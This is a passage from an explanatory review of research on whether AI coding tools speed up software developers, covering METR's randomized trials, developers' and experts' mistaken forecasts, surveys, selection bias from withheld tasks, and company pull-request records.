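**The study had only 16 developers.** Each worked on issues with and without AI allowed, so the result doesn't depend on comparing fast programmers with slow ones. The small sample is a bigger problem for generalizing to other developers and for claims about subgroups. The correction about Cursor experience shows how much one person can change a subgroup estimate. The sample may also include too few people who rely heavily on AI, since they had a reason to refuse a study that would take it away for half their tasks. One participant said afterwards that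 he was unlikely to join another such study for this reason. Becker and colleagues heard no such concern while recruiting, but people who never applied would not have told them.

### Where the same causes would apply

Familiarity should have a similar effect on anyone who maintains software they know well, including inside a company. The effect should be much weaker for someone who has just joined a project or is learning a new programming language. Experts also face unfamiliar tasks. One developer in the trial didn't know how to write a test for his project's user interface, and found Cursor "super helpful" for it.

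Size and complexity cause fewer problems in a small new project, where a model can take in all the code and there are few existing features to break. Newman suggests that some of the enthusiasm inside AI companies comes from projects like these, such as short programs for training experiments. Large commercial codebases are more like the repositories in the trial, but their reviewers vary in strictness. Cleaning up the code takes less time if nobody minds an awkward style, and a prototype that its author will soon throw away may need no cleanup.

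Of the five factors, unreliable output depends most directly on the model, so it's the one later models are most likely to have reduced. Better models should also cope better with large repositories. But they can't take into account an unwritten reason for keeping a line of code unless someone supplies it or they can infer it from the code's history. Newman thinks part of the problem in 2025 was that some coding tools limited how much of the project they sent to the model, to save money and time. Sending more would fix that part. Maintainers can also write down more of what they know, though new projects have little such knowledge to record.

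Anyone who judges the benefit of AI by feel could be over-optimistic about it. This does little harm on tasks where AI saves time, because using it is the right choice anyway. But in a mature project, an over-optimistic expert can keep prompting long after it would have been quicker to write the code by hand.

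## How developers and experts misjudged the effect

The 16 developers in METR's trial expected AI to save them time, and when they finished, they still believed it had. Becker and colleagues recorded both beliefs and asked outside experts to predict the result, so they could compare these guesses with the measured times.

### How the researchers collected the forecasts

Before the coin flip for each issue, developers estimated how long the work would take without AI tools and how long it would take if they used AI to the best of their ability. Across all 246 issues, their estimates averaged about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it, or 24% less time.

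After the trial, developers gave one estimate of how AI had affected their speed across all their issues. They entered 2 for twice as fast, 0.5 for twice as slow, and 1 for no difference. The researchers weighted the answers by the number of issues each person had completed, so the developer with 28 issues counted 14 times as much as the one with two. On average, developers believed that AI had reduced their completion times by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase. Exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last issue, so some of these estimates may rest on fairly old memories.

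The experts were further off. On average, 34 economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The economists were mostly academics and PhD students, while the machine-learning group also included people from leading AI companies. Becker and colleagues gave both groups a description of the trial, statistics on the repositories and figures on the developers' experience with AI tools. The trial was still running, so the researchers didn't yet know the result.

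Each expert had to guess the average time without AI divided by the average time with AI allowed. The payment in dollars was

50 × (1 − (true answer − guess)²)

or nothing if this came out negative, and about a third of the experts could earn up to $100 instead of $50. On this scale the measured result is about 0.84. At the $50 rate, a guess of 1 (no effect) would earn about $49, and a guess of 1.6, close to the experts' average, about $21. The researchers acknowledge that the rule doesn't always reward people for reporting their true belief, because any guess that is off by more than 1 pays the same nothing. With so little money at stake, this probably didn't matter much.

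The experts' optimism was also reasonable given the research at the time. All six earlier studies that Becker and colleagues compare with their own had found gains, of 21% to 65%, although most used artificial tasks or counted output such as lines of code. The developers had less reason to misjudge the effect, since they knew the projects and had just done the work.

### What the developers got right

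Developers were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for AI-allowed issues and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Developers also seem to have been about right on how long they needed without AI. The average issue took two hours, and AI-allowed issues took 34% longer than AI-disallowed ones in the raw averages, which works out to roughly 135 minutes and 100 minutes. Developers had forecast 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed issues. For the AI-allowed issues, they had forecast 87 minutes with AI and 116 without it, both below the actual average. The error was therefore almost entirely about work with AI, though chance in the random assignment could account for part of it.

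Developers forecast much too large a time saving overall, but they seem to have had some idea of which issues AI would help with more. The slowdown was smaller on issues where they had forecast larger savings, and it disappeared where they expected to save a third of the time or more. These groups of issues are small, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

### Why the belief survived the work

One possible explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of misjudgment with 1,237 American adults and 24 small tasks, such as summarizing an article or finding a spelling error. Some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Predictions for unaided work were accurate on average,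 but work with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Overall, AI made no clear difference to how long the tasks took, yet people who used it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale.

People made the same error in a larger set of experiments. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues report that people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds. Practice didn't correct this error. People who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. People who chose AI for those later tasks took about seven seconds longer.

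This looks a lot like the error the developers made, since they were also right about unaided work and wrong about work with AI. But the tasks took under five minutes, and the experiments compared one group's predictions with another group's times. The experiments also don't show that lower effort causes the error, because people made their predictions without doing the tasks first. The developers in METR's trial gave mixed reports on whether AI made their work easier. They also rated the effort of each issue from 1 to 5, and comparing those ratings with their beliefs about time would be a more direct test.

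Developers can like a tool without believing it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, reports that 86% were satisfied with it, although about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only 30 minutes a week.

A second explanation is that developers did each issue only once, with AI either allowed or disallowed, so they never saw how long the same work would have taken the other way. They could compare their AI-allowed issues with their AI-disallowed ones, but each developer had only about 15 issues, and these ranged from minutes to hours. By a rough calculation from the trial's standard error, the standard error for one developer with 15 issues would be about 0.32 on the log scale, four times that of the whole trial. Even with perfect records, a developer could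 not clearly distinguish the difference from chance unless AI-allowed issues took nearly twice as long.

Nobody has tested this explanation on the developers, but given the arithmetic, it's hard to see how they could have noticed a 19% increase in completion time. The explanation would also show why their estimate of the time saved barely moved, from 24% before the work to 20% after it, but not why they were optimistic in the first place.

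Memorable successes might explain why developers misjudged the effect of AI. The developer who thought AI had saved him three hours on Git hooks will probably remember that longer than the few minutes he spent on prompts for another issue. This is a guess, since the trial didn't test what developers remembered. Failures can be memorable too, and another developer recalled wasting at least an hour. Successes during the trial also can't have influenced the forecasts developers made before it, though earlier successes could have.

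None of this explains the error of the experts, who did none of the tasks and were further off than the developers. A simpler possibility is that nearly everyone started with the same high expectations, and the developers' experience was too noisy to correct them.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, also found a difference between perceived and measured gains. Positive results were most common in studies based on people's impressions, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced many more neutral and negative results. The questionnaires may explain part of this difference. If the only options are to agree or disagree that AI helped, someone who lost time gives the same answer as someone who noticed no change.

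### METR's 2026 survey

By 2026, people were reporting much larger gains. METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs between February and April and published the results in May. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), other researchers (71), and founders and managers (48). On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years and used AI agents for programming for seven months.

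This was a convenience sample, not a random one. METR recruited participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. About 70% of participants received payment, $200 on average.

METR asked respondents about value in three ways. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the tasks would have taken without AI.

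The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times for value and 3 times for speed. On one of the value questions, respondents also gave figures for other years:

| Date | Median change in value |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 (from memory) | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | 2 times |
| March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5 times |

The question about months and the one about the remaining fraction should have given about the same answer, but the results differed noticeably. If rewording the question can shift the median, respondents probably don't have a precise figure in mind.

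METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group METR examined. They may know about the 2025 error and correct for it, or they may correct too much. Their work may also differ from that of other groups, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI is most useful. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't tell from its survey which is right.

METR also examined the seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It could check public work from two of them, and is confident that both had overstated the change. Two others described things that METR doubted agents could do, and two gave too little information to judge. The seventh seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this increased quantity more than value. These were extreme answers, so they aren't good evidence about the median.

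### Why speed and value differ

People can correctly report that AI makes them three times as fast without producing three times as much value. When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, including tasks that weren't worth doing before.

METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If she keeps dividing her time equally, she produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI. The gain on this new set of tasks is 50%.

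The gain in value is somewhere in between, because the extra pull requests are worth something but she would not have chosen to spend four more hours on them. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The measures differ more when AI saves more time on a task. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes one hour. The gain is then 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. A 200% gain is three times the original speed, and a 124% gain is 2.2 times the original value, so a difference like the one in the survey can arise even if nobody misjudged anything. METR calls a job that people do only because AI made it quick a "Cadillac task".

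This ordering holds only if people know where AI saves them time. If they are over-optimistic, they may move work towards tasks where AI slows them down, and the order can reverse. The 2025 trial is a reason to worry about this.

### What the 2025 error says about the 2026 answers

There is no good reason to expect the survey's answers to contain the same error as the 2025 estimates. The developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (119 minutes instead of 80). Dividing the survey's answers by 1.5 would turn a threefold gain in speed into a twofold one, and a twofold gain in value into about 1.3 times. But the survey covered different people, many of whom don't maintain large, old projects, and they used newer tools. Its questions about value also measure something other than time. The error may have shrunk if expectations stayed high while the tools caught up, or grown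 if agents now take over more of the effort.

The 2025 result therefore neither refutes nor supports the survey, and METR thinks medians this high are plausible. Developers in 2025 reported a gain when the measured effect was a slowdown, so a reported gain is weak evidence of a real one. The survey's figure of 1.3 times for March 2025 matches what the trial's developers forecast at about that time, since 24% less time means working about 1.3 times as fast. The two groups held similar beliefs, which turned out to be wrong in the trial.

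The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. METR wants to survey its respondents again, which would show whether they report the 2.5 times they forecast for 2027. That would only compare one self-report with another, so measuring the error in 2026 self-reports would require a new trial with measured times.

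## The late-2025 follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial with measured times in August 2025. It published the results on 24 February 2026 and explained why it distrusted them. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write that the main problem was the growing number of developers who declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

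The second trial was much larger than the first. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on over 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The median developer had ten years of experience. METR kept the basic procedure but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 and recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The tools had also changed, as more open-source developers took up agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex during 2025.

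### The estimates and how people misread them

The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The returning developers' result is still a big change from the first trial, in which developers took 19% more time with AI. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the change is a little over twice its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. But the earlier figure covers all 16 developers, and the later one covers only the ten who came back and worked on different tasks for a third of the pay, so better AI is only one possible reason for the change.

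The smaller saving among new developers is a little surprising, since some of them worked on small new projects, where METR had expected AI to help more. But the estimate for the returning developers is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be the same in both groups.

METR reports these results as speedups with a minus sign. The sign means that completion time fell, but a negative speedup sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, has a table with a minus sign before both the first trial's 19%, which was extra time, and the second trial's 18%, which was time saved. A blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), wrongly reports that developers are still 19% slower.

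Others have made the opposite mistake of claiming that METR has now shown an 18% productivity gain. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a post on a software practitioner's blog, objects to this claim. The objection is fair, because METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect has grown since early 2025.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR found that selection effects biased its second trial, because the developers and tasks included differed from those left out in ways related to the result. Some developers would not join or stay if they had to do half their work without AI. One from the first trial described being torn between wanting to help and liking to use AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

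One new developer admitted to avoiding any issue that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would cut the time by 80% on four of them, to 12 minutes each, and by 5% on the other six, to 57 minutes each. With AI, all ten tasks would take 390 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 35%. If the developer keeps the first four out of the trial, the researchers will measure only the other six and find a saving of 5%. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because 5% is the correct figure for the tasks in the trial.

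A regression on the logarithm of time, like the one in the first trial, would make the contrast even greater. It averages proportional changes, so the four quick tasks lower the estimate more than they lower the total time. It would give about 49% less time for all ten tasks, but still 5% less for the remaining six.

The developer in this example withholds every task on which AI would help a lot. METR's 30% to 50% is a share of developers, and each of them withheld only some tasks. Suppose 40% of developers each held back half of the tasks that suit AI best, and everyone has the same mix of tasks as in the example. Then only 8 tasks in 100 are missing, and the measured saving is about 31%, close to the true 35%. METR thinks the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But nobody counted the missing tasks, and developers who never joined didn't submit any.

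### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR believes the true time saving is probably larger than the measured one, because the trial is missing the developers who expect the most from AI and the tasks on which they expect it to help most. There is no obvious selection in the other direction, since developers who dislike AI can work without it even on "AI-allowed" tasks and so have little reason to refuse to take part.

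This argument only works if developers can tell where AI will save them time. The forecasts in the first trial suggest that they partly can, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias. Their forecasts are a much worse guide to the size of the bias, so a developer who says AI would cut a task from 20 hours to two is still guessing about work nobody timed.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, counts the refusals among his reasons to believe that AI gives a sizeable gain, writing that developers' preference for using it "precluded" a randomized trial (Kwa, 2026). The refusals show that people value the tools a great deal, but not that the tools save time, since most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor despite the average slowdown.

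The lower pay also makes the refusals harder to interpret. The second trial paid $50 an hour, a third of the first trial's rate. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more of AI, and that the pay cut also contributed. It paid returning and new developers the same rate, so it can't compare the two explanations directly.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up mainly on the hard ones, this would hide some of the time that AI saves, just as the withheld tasks do. Fixing the list of tasks beforehand can't prevent this, because developers give up on tasks after random assignment.

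Agents that run in the background cause a different problem, because they make it unclear how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated during the 60 minutes that the agent runs. The task would take 50 minutes without AI. If the developer reports 20 minutes, AI appears to cut the time by 60%, but if the developer reports 80, AI appears to increase it by 60%. The first answer leaves out any time lost switching between tasks, and the second includes an hour that the developer spent on other work. Several developers told METR that they found such tasks hard to time.

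Unlike the withheld tasks, this could bias the estimate in either direction. Differences in the quality of the finished work, which some developers also mentioned, could do the same. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but they are a reason not to treat the measured saving as a strict minimum.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, makes a stronger claim. It says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, though it also calls the trial method unreliable. The two intervals alone don't support a claim that strong. The case for a real saving also relies on the likely direction of the selection effect and on what participants told METR, and the first trial showed that participants' impressions can be far off.

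### A reanalysis of the data

METR published the dataset, so outsiders can check how much the effect varies. A blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), combined both groups and found that developers took 6% less time with AI allowed. Averaging METR's two estimates, weighted by precision, gives about the same figure. The interval from this rough calculation runs from about 16% less time to 5% more, so even the combined data are compatible with no effect.

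TFD then looked for the kinds of tasks where AI helped most. On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, they took 12% less time with it, compared with 5% less on the others. This is weak evidence that developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference. AI can also save an hour only on a task that takes more than an hour without it, so the comparison is partly between long and short tasks.

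TFD compared developers using a model with a separate effect for each person. The average estimated time saving was 7%, and the largest for any one developer was 25%.

Finally, TFD roughly estimates what the trial would have found without the selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing. It also assumes that AI saves an extra 7 percentage points of time on the missing tasks (the difference between 12% and 5%), and that the missing developers resemble the best developer, who saved 25%. Adjusting only for the missing tasks means averaging about 7% and 14%, which gives roughly 10%. The same adjustment for the best developer means averaging 25% and 32%, which gives roughly 29%. The average of these two results is a time saving of about 20%.

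TFD deliberately chose values that lead to a large saving and says the result is not a best guess. Its assumption that half of all tasks are missing is much stronger than METR's finding that up to half of developers withheld some tasks. But the calculation may greatly understate the time saved on the missing tasks. A task that goes from 20 hours to two takes 90% less time, which is a larger reduction than TFD found for any group of tasks or any developer.

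The answer depends almost entirely on these two unknowns. Suppose the 6% saving is right for the tasks in the trial and AI would cut the time for each missing task by 80%. If the missing tasks make up 10% of the work, measured by how long it would take by hand, the overall saving is about 13%. At 40%, it is about 36%. The dataset can't show which share is closer to the truth, because it doesn't include the missing tasks.

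### METR's options for a new design

In February METR described six kinds of research that it wanted to pursue instead. Each avoids some of the selection, but at a cost:

| Design | What it improves | What it makes worse or leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Developers have less reason to refuse or to withhold tasks | A short burst of work may not resemble normal work, and long tasks don't fit |
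| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, so tasks with and without it differ |
| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI, and many kinds of workers can answer | Beliefs replace measured times |
| Fixed tasks, with or without AI | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks aren't the developers' own, and people can still refuse to join |
| Tests of agents working alone | Refusals by developers no longer matter | The results don't show how much an agent helps a person |
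| One condition per developer for all tasks | There is less selection of individual tasks | Refusals become more likely and the estimate less precise |

Shorter trials with better pay would keep the most of the original design, including random assignment and developers' own tasks. They should work best for developers who are reluctant to give up AI but would do so for a few days at $150 an hour. They would help less with a 20-hour task that a developer expects AI to finish in two hours, since few people would risk having to do it without AI, even for good pay.

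If each developer worked only with AI or only without it, differences between developers would add to the noise. Suppose the 57 developers differ enough that a fairly slow one takes 1.5 times as long as the average one on the same work (a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale). Then even with unlimited tasks per person, AI would have to save about 19% of the time before the confidence interval excluded zero. The measured saving of 6% would be far too small to detect. Half the developers would also have to give up AI completely, and many already objected to giving it up for half their tasks.

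Company records of ordinary work avoid the refusals, but someone has to interpret them. Kwa starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the rest. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

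That result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers who had tasks in both conditions wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy, an estimate Kwa calls "sketchy", the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4 times. He then estimates a gain in research output of 1.84 to 2.08 times, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code. People may also now write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, which would further lower the average value of a line. Kwa still thinks a gain of about 2.5 times is reasonable, but notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

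METR has since used much richer records to study whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, it examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

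Without a control group, this attribution is a matter of judgment. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't easily check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

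In their post, the software practitioner doubts that an effective controlled experiment is still practical now that everyone uses AI. METR got around part of this problem in a small pilot by randomly assigning people to different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, gave every participant the same job, making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Each person had eight hours of active working time and used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models.

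People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, about 45% less time. Participants couldn't choose an easier task or hold back a suitable one, and nobody had to work without AI.

The pilot used a single task with a numerical score, so it's a poor guide to work on an old project full of unwritten rules. Counting only active time reduces some of the confusion caused by agents that run in the background, but a model could lower that count by working unattended for longer, without finishing any sooner. The 1.8 figure compares one model with another, so somebody would still have to do the task without AI to show how much either model saves.

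## Other trials and company records of code output

METR's pilot gave everyone the same job and compared two AI models. Several earlier trials also used fixed jobs, but compared programmers who had AI with programmers who didn't, and found that AI saved time. Other studies count what programmers produce, such as pull requests or lines of code, and often find increases too. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* lists 187 measures used in research on coding assistants and productivity, and a typical study uses about five of them. The choice of measure is one reason other researchers found gains where METR found a slowdown.

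### Time on a fixed task

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers through the online marketplace Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. The server had to read the text of a web request and return the right reply, but it didn't have to handle network traffic. The programmers started from a template with 12 visible tests and were timed until their code first passed all 12. They earned $20 to $160, depending on their speed.

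Programmers with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% confidence interval 21% to 89% less). These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. Leaving out the 10 with Copilot and 15 without it who didn't finish weakens the randomization a little. If Copilot kept some slower programmers from giving up, the true saving is larger than the measured one.

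The task suited AI very well because many people have written simple web servers before, the instructions were complete, and the new code didn't have to fit existing code. Three of the likely causes of the slowdown in METR's trial (familiarity with the repository, its size, and unwritten knowledge about it) couldn't arise here. Nobody reviewed the code, and Peng and colleagues did not examine its quality. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

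Like the developers in METR's trial, the programmers who had used Copilot misjudged AI's effect on their productivity. They estimated that it had made them 35% more productive, which was too low. Those who had only seen a one-minute video about Copilot also guessed 35%, so using it for an hour seems to have had little influence on what people believed about it.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested Google engineers on a more realistic task. It randomly assigned 96 engineers to work with or without three AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from a description. The engineers received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that records messages from a made-up product. This meant searching Google's codebase, editing several kinds of files and getting all the tests to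 pass.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. A regression on the logarithm of time, adjusted for seniority and working habits, gives 21% less time. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is compatible with no effect. The unadjusted difference in the logarithms was statistically significant. By chance, 44% of the AI group but 28% of the other group normally spent at least five hours a day on code, and such engineers were faster on this task. This imbalance probably explains some of the unadjusted difference.

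Google's engineers knew their company's tools well but had never seen the code they had to change, whereas the developers in METR's trial knew the code better than almost anyone. The Google trial also ended when the tests passed, so it didn't include time for review and the changes reviewers ask for. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own employer's products.

Time saved writing code could be lost later if other people find the code hard to work with. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some participants first added a feature to a web application, and the median time was 31% lower for those who used AI, though the researchers treat that figure as observational. They then randomly assigned the finished solutions to new programmers, who had to extend them without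 AI. Code written with AI's help took about as long to extend as other code, and the quality of the result did not differ significantly. That's reassuring about small additions by one person, but the experiment predates the wide use of agents, which can write far more code than anyone reads.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot with the agent OpenHands. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot worked on similar tasks with each tool, in random order. With OpenHands, they solved about 35% more tasks correctly and spent roughly half as much of their own time. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment didn't measure whether either tool saved time compared with working by hand.

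### Pull requests in randomized trials

The largest randomized evidence comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which combined experiments with 4,867 developers doing ordinary work at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to Copilot. At the unnamed company, everyone got access within two months, but some teams got it up to six weeks before others, according to MIT Sloan. The experiments ran in 2022 and 2023 with a version of Copilot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (InfoQ, 2024), so the results apply to early code completion, not to today's agents.

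Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week, measured as pull requests. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46% more. The interval is wide, even with almost 5,000 people, because the number of pull requests varies greatly between developers and from week to week for the same developer. According to DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity*, Microsoft was the only company whose separate results showed a statistically significant increase in pull requests.

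Junior developers and recent hires increased their output by 27% to 39%, and senior developers by 8% to 13%. The junior developers and recent hires were also more likely to use Copilot. The small gain among senior developers is reasonably consistent with METR's trial, where almost all the developers were experts on the code. But only Microsoft supplied data on experience, and the estimates for each group are less precise than the overall estimate, which was already imprecise.

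Other studies had mixed results on whether experience affects how much programmers gain from AI. Less experienced programmers also seemed to gain more in Peng and colleagues' trial, while senior engineers may have gained more at Google. Neither difference was statistically clear. How well a person knows the particular code may matter more than years in the profession, but none of these trials measured that.

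A developer can produce more pull requests without doing more useful work, by splitting a large change into several small ones or using AI for minor improvements of little value. AI can also introduce a bug, and the repair counts as another pull request. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26. If three of the extra six come from splitting, two repair bugs that AI introduced and one adds a feature, the count has risen by 30% but useful work has risen by only about 5%.

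The count also leaves out other people's time. If each of the six takes a colleague half an hour to review, the team spends three more hours a month on reviews. The count can also understate AI's benefit, because it doesn't rise when a developer uses AI to make each pull request more thorough. METR avoided these problems by fixing the list of tasks in advance and timing each one.

In the three company experiments, pull requests rose by 26% but commits by only 14%. That is about 10% fewer commits per pull request, which would suggest that developers had started to split their work into smaller pull requests, but the estimates are so noisy that the drop could just as easily be chance. DX notes that the share of successful builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) did not fall, so there is no sign that developers were submitting broken code, though code that builds successfully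 may still not be worth having.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

The most detailed company records from 2026 cover much newer tools, but they are observational. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by using AI. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

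The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These averages cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The increase reflects everything that changed at the company during that time, including the pressure to reach the target.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while the colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown 1.5 times and the colleagues' 1.2 times, so the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

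The answer depends a lot on how strictly one makes this comparison:

| Calculation | Pull requests per developer |
| --- | --- |
| Raw averages, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer against their own past, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 times |
| The same, also adjusted for changes in each calendar month | 1.46 times |
| Average increase over all months of AI use, adjusted for calendar month | 1.22 times |
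| Average increase, compared only with people not yet using AI | 1.14 to 1.18 times |

He and colleagues prefer 1.46. The averages in the last two rows are lower partly because they include people's first months with AI, and the gain grew with use. The estimates in the last row are also not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these estimates are too low, because the strictest methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to a general trend over time when AI may have caused it. That's plausible, since a change that affects nearly everyone at once looks the same as a general trend. But the effect of a target that everyone was trying to reach would look the same too.

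Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Someone who starts a big new project may adopt a new tool in the same month, and productive people have more occasions to use AI. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that has the same problem. Engineers opened roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but they may also have had the most coding to do in those weeks.

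The researchers checked whether developers were inflating their pull request counts to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into more pull requests should have made them smaller. Output rose only slightly when the announcement was made, and much more as individual developers used AI. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Features and bug fixes increased more than pull requests in general.

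These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, though the check on pull request size is weaker than it looks. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. If AI code takes that many more lines to do the same work, developers could split their work into more pull requests and each one could still be longer than before. Bug fixes grew even faster than features (2.6 times against 2.1 times), and the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

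The company merged most of the extra work. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality because review changed over the same period. The number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84%. Something similar may be happening in open-source projects, where 79% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026).

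Developers who used AI made 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, where the estimate is also compatible with no change. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. This comparison within one company matches the pattern that METR's researchers expected from their interviews.

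As output grew, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. This spending is small compared with an engineer's salary, but it doesn't include the cost of reviewers' time.

### Effects on maintenance

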